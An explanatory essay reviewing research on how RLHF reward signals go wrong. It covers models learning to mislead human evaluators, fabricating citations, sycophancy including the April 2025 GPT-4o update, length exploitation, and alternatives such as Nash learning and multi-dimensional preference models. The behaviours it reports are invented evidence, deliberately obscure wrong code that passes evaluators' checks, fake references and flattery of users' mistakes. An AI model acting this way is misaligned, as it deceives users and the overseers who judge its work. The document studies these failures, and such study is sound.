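In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged the outputs, and the researchers also knew which ones were correct. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

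The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, then optimised both with PPO. They tried two learned rewards for the reading task. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The task-specific one was trained on human judgements of answers with supporting arguments. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was a simple rule designed to imitate how people check code.

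For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, and earned more for correct judgements. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

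Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
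| Programming, simulated reward | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

These figures can also be used to estimate how much the share of wrongly approved outputs rose. Evaluators make two kinds of error, approving wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones. The approval rate plus the error rate therefore equals the share of outputs that are correct plus twice the share that are wrong but approved. If the share of correct outputs didn't change, the share that were wrong but approved rose by half the combined increase in the two rates, or about 8 percentage points for the general reward, 11 for the task-specific one and 14 for programming. On that assumption, practically all the extra approval in programming went to incorrect programs. With the task-specific reward, wrongly approved answers rose by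 more than total approval, so people must also have approved fewer correct answers than before.

Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before) and used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases. A few gullible people don't account for the increase either, since 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the model's work after RLHF.

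The reading model invented evidence before RLHF too, but afterwards the evidence it invented was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

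In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward and evaluated the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' false approvals increased much less than before. So PPO could make these models more accurate when the reward measured accuracy.

### What the feedback left out

The programming result is the clearest evidence of misspecification. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS, and 0 to the rest. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than correctness did (0.49).

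The rule thus imitated human approval well, but it gave a program that passed two easy tests the same score as one that passed all 34, so optimising the score did not favour the correct program. Limited data can't be the cause, because the rule was not fitted to comparisons, and imitating the same evaluators more closely would not have added the missing tests. However, the feedback was simulated. The result shows what happens when a reward is based on the kind of checks people make, but a reward model trained on real judgements of code might have learned something else.

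The reading results have more possible explanations. The general reward was trained on 38,716 comparisons of everyday chatbot answers, so distribution shift may have contributed. The task-specific reward was trained on only 8,525 examples, so estimation error is plausible. Its labellers had no time limit, so hurried labelling does not explain the result.

The reward model may also have lacked access to the passage. The paper's table of training data lists only the question, options, answer and argument as inputs to the task-specific reward. Without the passage, a reward model could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, however many judgements it learned from. The table doesn't list the passage among the policy's inputs either. If the policy also lacked it, training could improve the policy's arguments much more easily than its answers, and the experiment would be weaker evidence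 about RLHF in general. But some of the policy's arguments quote the passage, so the table may be abbreviated.

Whatever the causes, the direction of the result matches the theory of evaluators with partial information, in which RLHF improves how good an output looks to them. But Wen and colleagues compared only one policy before RLHF with one after it in each setup, so they did not measure whether the gap between approval and correctness grows as optimisation pressure increases. They also gave evaluators three minutes for a passage that most people would need about 15 minutes to read. With more time, evaluators would probably have caught more of the errors.

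### Invented citations

References can also make an answer look well supported when it isn't. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters at various stages of post-training, then checked whether the works they cited existed. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models as a group, a difference of 41.5 percentage points across 15 model checkpoints. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

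Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works existed. It ranked the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. A rater who counted citations without checking them would therefore reward fabrication.

That doesn't establish that real raters did so. The study compares existing checkpoints from before and after post-training and never varies the reward. A model that had only become better at following instructions would also supply more citations on request. The study's registered prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting failed. A language model with web search did the checking, and only one person validated its verdicts. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven".

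### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with the user takes even less effort than writing a persuasive argument or a long list of sources. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call traits such as agreement and length "survivor features" because they survive the compression of preferences into a single number. Optimisation then amplifies these traits because they are easier to produce than a better answer.

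In AI research, sycophancy means endorsing what a user seems to believe even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether reward models give sycophantic responses higher scores and what happens as optimisation pressure rises. They added a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

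They then varied n in best-of-n sampling. A larger n made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less likely to agree where the reward was higher for correction. The researchers had measured which was higher using responses from a different model, so the test did more than confirm that selecting responses by a score raises that score. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but that comparison covers only one level of optimisation pressure.

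The covariance rule from earlier holds for any property of a response, so we can also use it to predict how agreement with the user's mistake changes under exponential reweighting. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the mistake 30% of the time on every prompt. On 35% of prompts, the reward scores every agreeing response 1 point higher than every correcting one, and on the other 65% it scores every agreeing response 1 point lower.

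| λ | Agreement where the reward favours it | Agreement where the reward favours correction | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 96% | 1% | 34% |

The average improves slightly at first, even though the policy gets much worse on a third of the prompts. An engineer who tracked only the overall sycophancy rate would see little wrong at λ = 2.

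Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias towards agreement to the labels. They assume unlimited data and human choices that the Bradley–Terry model can fit exactly. Agreeing responses then get a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if the average log-odds of an agreeing response beating a correcting one are positive. Agreeing responses can win more often and still get the lower average reward. Suppose they beat one correction in ten only 1% of the time and each of the other nine 60% of the time. They win 54% of these comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

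People's choices seem to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and co-workers, which found that responses matching a user's beliefs are more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find such responses kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. If they share the misconception, labels from someone other than the person who wrote the prompt should help, though this is still a conjecture. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. Quality checks based on agreement between raters would then not remove it.

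Scores from public reward models can't show whether the labels are at fault. A reward model may give a false answer a high score because its raters liked agreement, or because the model can't distinguish true answers from false ones. Better labels would address the first problem, but the second would require a more capable reward model or one that can look up facts. The theory isolates the effect of the labels by assuming that the second problem doesn't occur.

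### Length

The summarisation study allows a direct comparison of how people and the reward model judge length. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and a second group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The largest reward model tested scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, these rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model, drops of about 8 and 20 percentage points. Some of the shorter edits may have been weaker improvements, which would explain the drop among people, but the reward model's extra drop is an error in the reward and not in the labels.

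The policies learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length cut their win rate against the originals by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the largest policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so people may have wanted some of the added length.

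Wen and colleagues cite a less favourable case from Singhal and co-workers, in which a model trained on votes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write long answers of lower quality. Both cases compare models with and without RLHF, and they show that it can lengthen answers. But neither measures how length changes with n or λ, so the evidence that more optimisation pressure amplifies a bias is stronger for agreement than for length.

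### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system involved GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

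OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before release, the combined model also generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive, and later called that decision wrong.

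OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative than its account of what it did and saw. Its early assessment was that the changes together may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Testing this explanation would require training a model without the thumbs signal, or with the same signals in different proportions, and neither account gives results from such a model.

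If the explanation is right, the main fault was in how OpenAI weighted the signals. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 1 point below a candid one, the user ratings score it 1.5 points above, and the total reward is the primary signal plus w times the user ratings. The agreeing answer then has an advantage of 1.5w − 1, which is −0.25 at w = 0.5 and +0.5 at w = 1. With λ = 4, a policy that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would agree 14% of the time at w = 0.5 and 76% of the time at w = 1. More optimisation reduces sycophancy when w is below two thirds and increases it when w is above, so a modest change in the weights can reverse the effect of optimisation. OpenAI's accounts compare the old version with the new one but don't report how hard it optimised either.

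The weights can't be the whole explanation, because a signal that tracked what OpenAI wanted would have done no harm at any weight. A shortage of ratings also seems unlikely to be the cause, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer at the time, and OpenAI blamed the outcome on too much attention to short-term feedback. The user trials relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they too could show that people liked the new version but not whether its advice was good for them.

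OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Long-term satisfaction would supply information that a single rating lacks, such as whether a user later regrets a decision the model encouraged, but it would still miss mistakes that users never discover.

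## Does changing the representation achieve what more optimisation cannot?

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction changes what the reward measures, not how hard it is optimised. Researchers have proposed similar changes to handle cyclic preferences, disagreement between users and information missing from the labels. A change that fixes one of these problems may not help with the others.

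### A policy that no rival can beat

A single score per response cannot express a cycle. One remedy is a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. It makes a separate prediction for each pair of the brief, thorough and funny answers A, B and C, so it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

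This leaves the optimiser without a number to maximise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train the policy to do well against any rival policy. They look for the policy π that maximises

the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(a response from π beats a response from π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and people's preferences decide who wins. If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching to another.

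The solution for the cycle is an even mixture of the three answers. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always answers A ties with A, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, so it wins with probability 1/2 + (b − c)/6. Similarly, a rival that always answers B wins with probability 1/2 + (c − a)/6, and one that always answers C wins with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/6. For none of these rivals to win more than half the time, the policy needs b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so each probability must be one third.

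RLHF wouldn't find this mixture. The fitted Bradley–Terry reward gives all three answers the same score, so optimising it leaves the reference policy unchanged at every λ. If the reference policy answers A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, a policy that always answers C beats it 64% of the time.

Nash learning is also less sensitive to small changes in who the raters are. Suppose the group that ranks the answers in the order A, B, C makes up 34% of raters and the other two groups 33% each. A then gets a slightly higher reward than the others, and RLHF without a KL penalty would always answer A. The Nash solution answers A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an almost even mixture reflects a divided population better than a single answer does.

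The even mixture doesn't make people happier on average, though. With three equal groups, each answer is one group's favourite, another's second choice and the third's last choice. If a first choice has the same utility for every group, and the same holds for second and third choices, then all policies that ignore the user's group have the same average utility. The even mixture gives each user their least favourite answer a third of the time. Each rater's own preferences are consistent, so a policy conditioned on the user's group could always give that user their favourite.

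A policy that keeps improving against its current self can cycle forever without reaching the Nash solution. Munos and colleagues instead train the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, with a KL penalty of weight τ. They prove that a policy free to adjust every response's probability separately converges to the penalised game's solution. After T steps, the KL divergence from the solution to the policy is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). Their experiments used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, for which the bound is still 12.5 nats, so the theorem guarantees little about training runs of that length.

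### Making room for cycles in the embedding

Pairwise models are slow when there are many candidates, because comparing K responses takes on the order of K² predictions. The predictions can also depend on which response comes first in the input. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a General Preference Model, which processes each response once and gives it several coordinates instead of one score.

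In the simplest version, each response is a point in the plane. For responses with coordinates (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the log-odds that the first beats the second are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, this reduces to a₁ − a₂, the Bradley–Terry model. If both coordinates can vary, the model can also express a cycle. For example, if A, B and C are equally far from the origin and 120 degrees apart, in anticlockwise order, then A is usually preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. At a distance of about 0.89, each of these preferences has probability two thirds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, the model can express any set of pairwise preferences among a finite number of responses.

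Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four small datasets of cyclic preferences, with between 216 and 363 examples each. It predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model was right 50% to 63% of the time. No scalar reward can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum of about 67%, although Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing.

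The researchers created the cycles artificially by taking responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. An ordinary reward model given the criterion for each comparison would have no cycle to represent. The paper also gives a few examples of cycles under a fixed criterion, but its main test shows what the model can represent and doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

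On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best version built on a 2-billion-parameter language model scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench compares one good response with one bad response at a time, so these gains don't show that cycles were the problem. The extra coordinates may instead have made the training data easier to fit, which would also explain why they helped the larger model less.

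### Keeping groups of users apart

When users disagree, the reward has to depend on whose preferences it is predicting. Suppose 60% of users value a blunt answer at 1 and a warm one at 0, while the other 40% value them the other way round. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that user's own values. A reward fitted to the pooled choices scores the blunt answer 0.19 higher for everyone. Separate rewards for the two groups score each group's favourite 1 higher. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the average utilities are as follows.

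| KL divergence (nats) | Average utility, pooled reward | Average utility, separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Even at full pressure, optimising the pooled reward achieves less than optimising the separate rewards does at 0.1 nats. More optimisation can't close the gap, because a policy trained on the pooled reward treats both groups alike. The separate rewards do better only because someone recorded each rater's group and the policy can tell which group a user is in.

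Without that record, the remaining options are weaker. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores can reveal that something is missing and let an optimiser avoid answers that some people may strongly dislike, but they can't identify those people. Another approach is to sort raters into clusters by their choices, fit a reward to each cluster and maximise the reward of the worst-off cluster. This requires enough information about each rater. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result by Qin and co-workers that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

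Multi-objective rewards separate qualities rather than people. A model might score helpfulness, honesty and safety separately, which requires labels for each. This would have kept the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF apart. But if engineers add the scores using fixed weights, the policy again maximises one number, and the same weights apply to everyone. Separate scores help most when the weights can change with the user or the prompt, or when a quality such as safety must meet a minimum however high the other scores are.

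### How much average utility can each method lose?

Many systems have neither group labels nor several comparisons from each user. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between two answers, the labels were the same however strongly the minority felt, because each person always chose the answer they valued more. If people instead choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the strength of their preferences affects the labels. Someone who values one answer 5 points more than the other chooses it 99% of the time, while someone who values it 1 point more chooses it 73% of the time. The labels still reflect strength only partly, because a preference five times as strong moves the choice rate only about twice as far from 50%.

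Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve within a KL limit to the average utility of the method's own policy under the same limit. Using the same limit for both policies matches their optimisation pressure. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers one response to another with probability σ(β × the difference in utility), where β measures how consistent people's choices are and is the same for everyone. They also consider one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any form.

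Under these assumptions, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

If users choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, so Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. This guarantee holds for any reference policy and any KL limit, and for other limits such as one on the chi-squared divergence.

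No method can guarantee less distortion if each user provides only one comparison and there are many possible answers. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Users' choices then split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of answers, so the special answer can't be identified from the comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.023 and every other answer's is only 0.010. Several comparisons from the same user could in principle help, because a method could look for patterns across that user's choices, but the same lower limit on distortion still applies to Nash learning and RLHF.

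RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this model, and it is worse than that of Nash learning. Without a KL limit, they never lose more than a factor of 5.5 when β = 4.6. With a KL limit, their worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β. A version of the example used by Gölz and colleagues shows why.

| Answer | Value to 96% of users | Value to 4% of users | Average utility | Win rate against the popular answer |
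|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |
| Passable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve the popular answer. The niche answer beats the popular one slightly more often than the passable answer does, so its reward is about 0.12 higher than the passable answer's. In a direct comparison, however, the passable answer would beat the niche one 69% of the time. Suppose also that the reference policy gives the passable and niche answers half the time each and practically never gives the popular one. With a limit of 0.69 nats, RLHF moves to the niche answer and gets an average utility of 0.04. Nash learning uses the direct comparison and moves to the passable answer, for an average of 0.19.

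This is the best evidence that changing the representation can achieve more at the same optimisation pressure, but it concerns worst cases. Ratios also exaggerate differences between small numbers. In the example with the special answer, the best policy is more than twice as good as the alternatives but only 0.013 better on a scale from 0 to 1. If every answer were worth at least 0.5 on average, no method could lose more than a factor of two. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can do under a KL limit when the comparisons come from the reference policy, which is closer to common practice. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no limit if the way engineers choose pairs makes some combinations unusually common.

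### Fresh comparisons

The problem in the last example came from which answers people had compared. If engineers sampled new pairs from the current policy, nearly all would consist of the passable answer and the niche one. A reward fitted to these pairs would still be an ordinary scalar reward, but it would rank the passable answer higher.

Raheja and Pochhi report a related theorem by Song and co-workers about which responses the comparisons must cover. Methods such as DPO that learn from a fixed dataset need it to cover the responses of every policy that training might consider, whereas methods that sample from the current policy only need the data to cover the responses of the best policy. But PPO collects no new preferences when it samples new responses, because it scores them all with the old reward model.

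A pairwise preference model should be easier to reuse from one round of training to the next. Munos and colleagues point out that the probability of preferring one response to another doesn't depend on how often the pair appears in the data. When a Bradley–Terry reward can't match every win rate, the fitted reward changes with how often each pair appears. This advantage assumes plenty of data and a model that can fit it, since any model is likely to be less accurate on kinds of response it has rarely seen.

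In the simulated relabelling described earlier, over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the labels came from a gold reward. A gold reward judges the tenth round as reliably as the first, while people may become less reliable. In the reading experiment, evaluators made more mistakes when they judged answers written after RLHF, so new labels from them under the same time limit would probably have been less reliable than labels for the original model's answers.

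A more expressive reward model wouldn't help with this problem either, because it would reproduce the errors in misleading labels more faithfully. Suppose raters prefer an answer with invented citations to each alternative 60% of the time. A good pairwise model will learn that rate accurately, and the Nash solution without a KL penalty is to give that answer every time, because it beats every alternative.

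### Written criteria

A rubric reward is meant to supply information that comparisons leave out. Someone writes a list of criteria for a prompt, a language model checks which ones a response meets, and the reward is a weighted total. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 4 for citing only real sources. A rater might like a response with invented citations without ever checking them, but the language model could check them if it had access to a library catalogue.

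The programming experiment described earlier suggests that better criteria can help. PPO made the programs more correct when the reward required them to pass the full set of tests, but not when it used the simulated reward, which in effect checked only two easy tests. The researchers trained one policy with each reward, so the comparison doesn't show how the results would change with more or less optimisation pressure.

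A rubric can fail for familiar reasons. It usually produces a single number, which can't represent cyclic preferences. Its weights fix in advance how disagreements are resolved, so a group whose priorities aren't reflected in them is no better off than under a pooled reward. Any quality missing from the rubric can decline as the listed ones improve, as in the recommendation example. The grader can also make mistakes. If it accepts any sentence that mentions a doctor, a policy can earn the 3 points with a vague disclaimer, and stronger optimisation will make that disclaimer more common. Adding a criterion to close one gap therefore also gives the policy another judgement to exploit.

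### Is one number good enough in practice?

Defenders of scalar rewards can reply that these failures are possible but rarely matter much. The summarisation experiments by Munos and colleagues give this view some support. They trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on about 93,000 human comparisons. The pairwise model reached about 78% accuracy on test comparisons and the reward model about 76%.

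The policies trained on them were also close. PaLM 2, a much larger language model, judged the summaries and preferred RLHF's to the initial model's 99% of the time, a higher rate than for any version of Nash learning. In direct comparisons with RLHF, the best version of Nash learning won 59.8% of the time. A version that trained only against itself won 48.9%, a difference from 50% that could be chance.

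The preference model used for training scored that last comparison very differently, at 74.1% in favour of self-play. The policy may have learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes. However, the 74.1% is adjusted for KL divergence and PaLM 2's figure isn't, so part of the difference could arise because the RLHF policy had moved further from the initial model.

Another version was trained only to beat the initial model, and it lost to RLHF 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to the preference model, which they call "preference hacking". Yet the preference model, with the KL adjustment, scored this version at 93% against the initial model, compared with 98% for self-play. A policy that had exploited the preference model should have scored higher, so poor optimisation seems a better explanation. Once a policy beats a weak opponent almost every time,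 most of its responses get nearly the same score, which gives training little information about which ones are better.

These runs weren't matched for optimisation pressure. The selected RLHF policy used a penalty weight of 0.05 and the Nash policies used 0.008, and their scores were on different scales. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult and that they weren't trying to show that either method is better.

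There is also a theoretical reason to expect small differences. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how far a set of pairwise preferences is from one that scoring each answer separately could produce. Their measure is the largest error that remains after fitting the best scores. On the log-odds scale, this error is zero for Bradley–Terry preferences and log 2, or about 0.69, for the cycle of brief, thorough and funny answers. It can also be above zero when preferences form a consistent ranking. For example, it is about 0.23 if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two thirds of the time.

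Koriyama and Liang prove that when this error is small, Nash learning ends up close to an RLHF solution. The first step of a natural Nash algorithm is almost the same as RLHF with a reward equal to each response's average advantage over the reference policy's responses. The second step adds a correction for the part of the preferences that scores can't express, and later steps change little. So if most preferences are nearly consistent with a single score, replacing the score gains little. The theorem applies as the error approaches zero, and doesn't establish whether people's preferences have an error that small.

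The case for scalar rewards is strongest where raters share a standard and can see what they are judging, as with short summaries. Preference cycles are then likely to involve answers of similar quality, where the choice matters less. But a small gain from modelling cycles doesn't imply a small gain from separating user groups or giving raters more information. In the example of blunt and warm answers, there are no cycles, yet fully optimising the pooled reward still loses two fifths of the achievable utility.

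### Crossing representations with pressure

An experiment would have to vary both the representation and the optimisation pressure to separate their effects. Researchers could train several reward models on the same comparisons, for example a pooled scalar reward, a pairwise model and a reward that takes the rater's group as an input. They would then optimise the same starting policy against each one and compare the results at the same KL divergences, say 1, 3, 10 and 30 nats. People with enough time and information would judge the answers, and the researchers would check correctness independently where possible.

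The experiment would need a few controls. If estimation error caused a gap between representations, the gap should shrink when the experiment is repeated with more comparisons. A model given shuffled group labels would have the same capacity as the one given real labels but no extra information. Because preferences might be cyclic, every policy should face the same fixed set of opponents. If optimisation could make up for a poor representation, the curve for that representation would catch up with the better one's at some KL divergence. If a richer model contained more errors to exploit, its curve might start higher and fall sooner.

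The policy-training experiments by Zhang and colleagues come fairly close to this design. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using either a Bradley–Terry reward or the General Preference Model. They repeated this comparison for each combination of two preference-model sizes and two training algorithms, giving four pairs of runs. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4-turbo compared the trained models' answers with a fixed set of its own. On the MT-Bench benchmark, GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers out of 10. The table shows the General Preference Model's average lead over Bradley–Terry across the four pairs.

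| Round | Win rate (percentage points) | Win rate adjusted for length (percentage points) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.9 | +0.3 | +0.02 |
| 2 | +2.8 | −1.6 | +0.16 |
| 3 | +2.8 | −3.2 | −0.21 |

The unadjusted lead barely changes, but the length-adjusted lead disappears by the second round and reverses by the third. In the third round, the General Preference Model's policies produced answers between 17% and 65% longer than those of their Bradley–Terry counterparts. The policy with the longest answers scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.03 for the model before training and 8.26 for the policy's Bradley–Terry counterpart. That policy accounts for most of the average fall in the MT-Bench column.

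Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may place more value on thorough answers that cover several aspects of a question. The policy may also have exploited a new error in the model, a tendency to overvalue length. In a further test that corrected for length during a single round of training, the two methods had almost identical adjusted win rates, 45.6% and 45.5%.

Policies trained for the same number of rounds can differ in KL divergence, and the richer model's scores could easily have pushed the policy further in each round. So the reversal could come from the representation, stronger optimisation pressure or both. Plotting the same win rates against each policy's measured KL divergence would help separate these explanations, but the language models' judgements of the answers would still need to be checked against human judgements.
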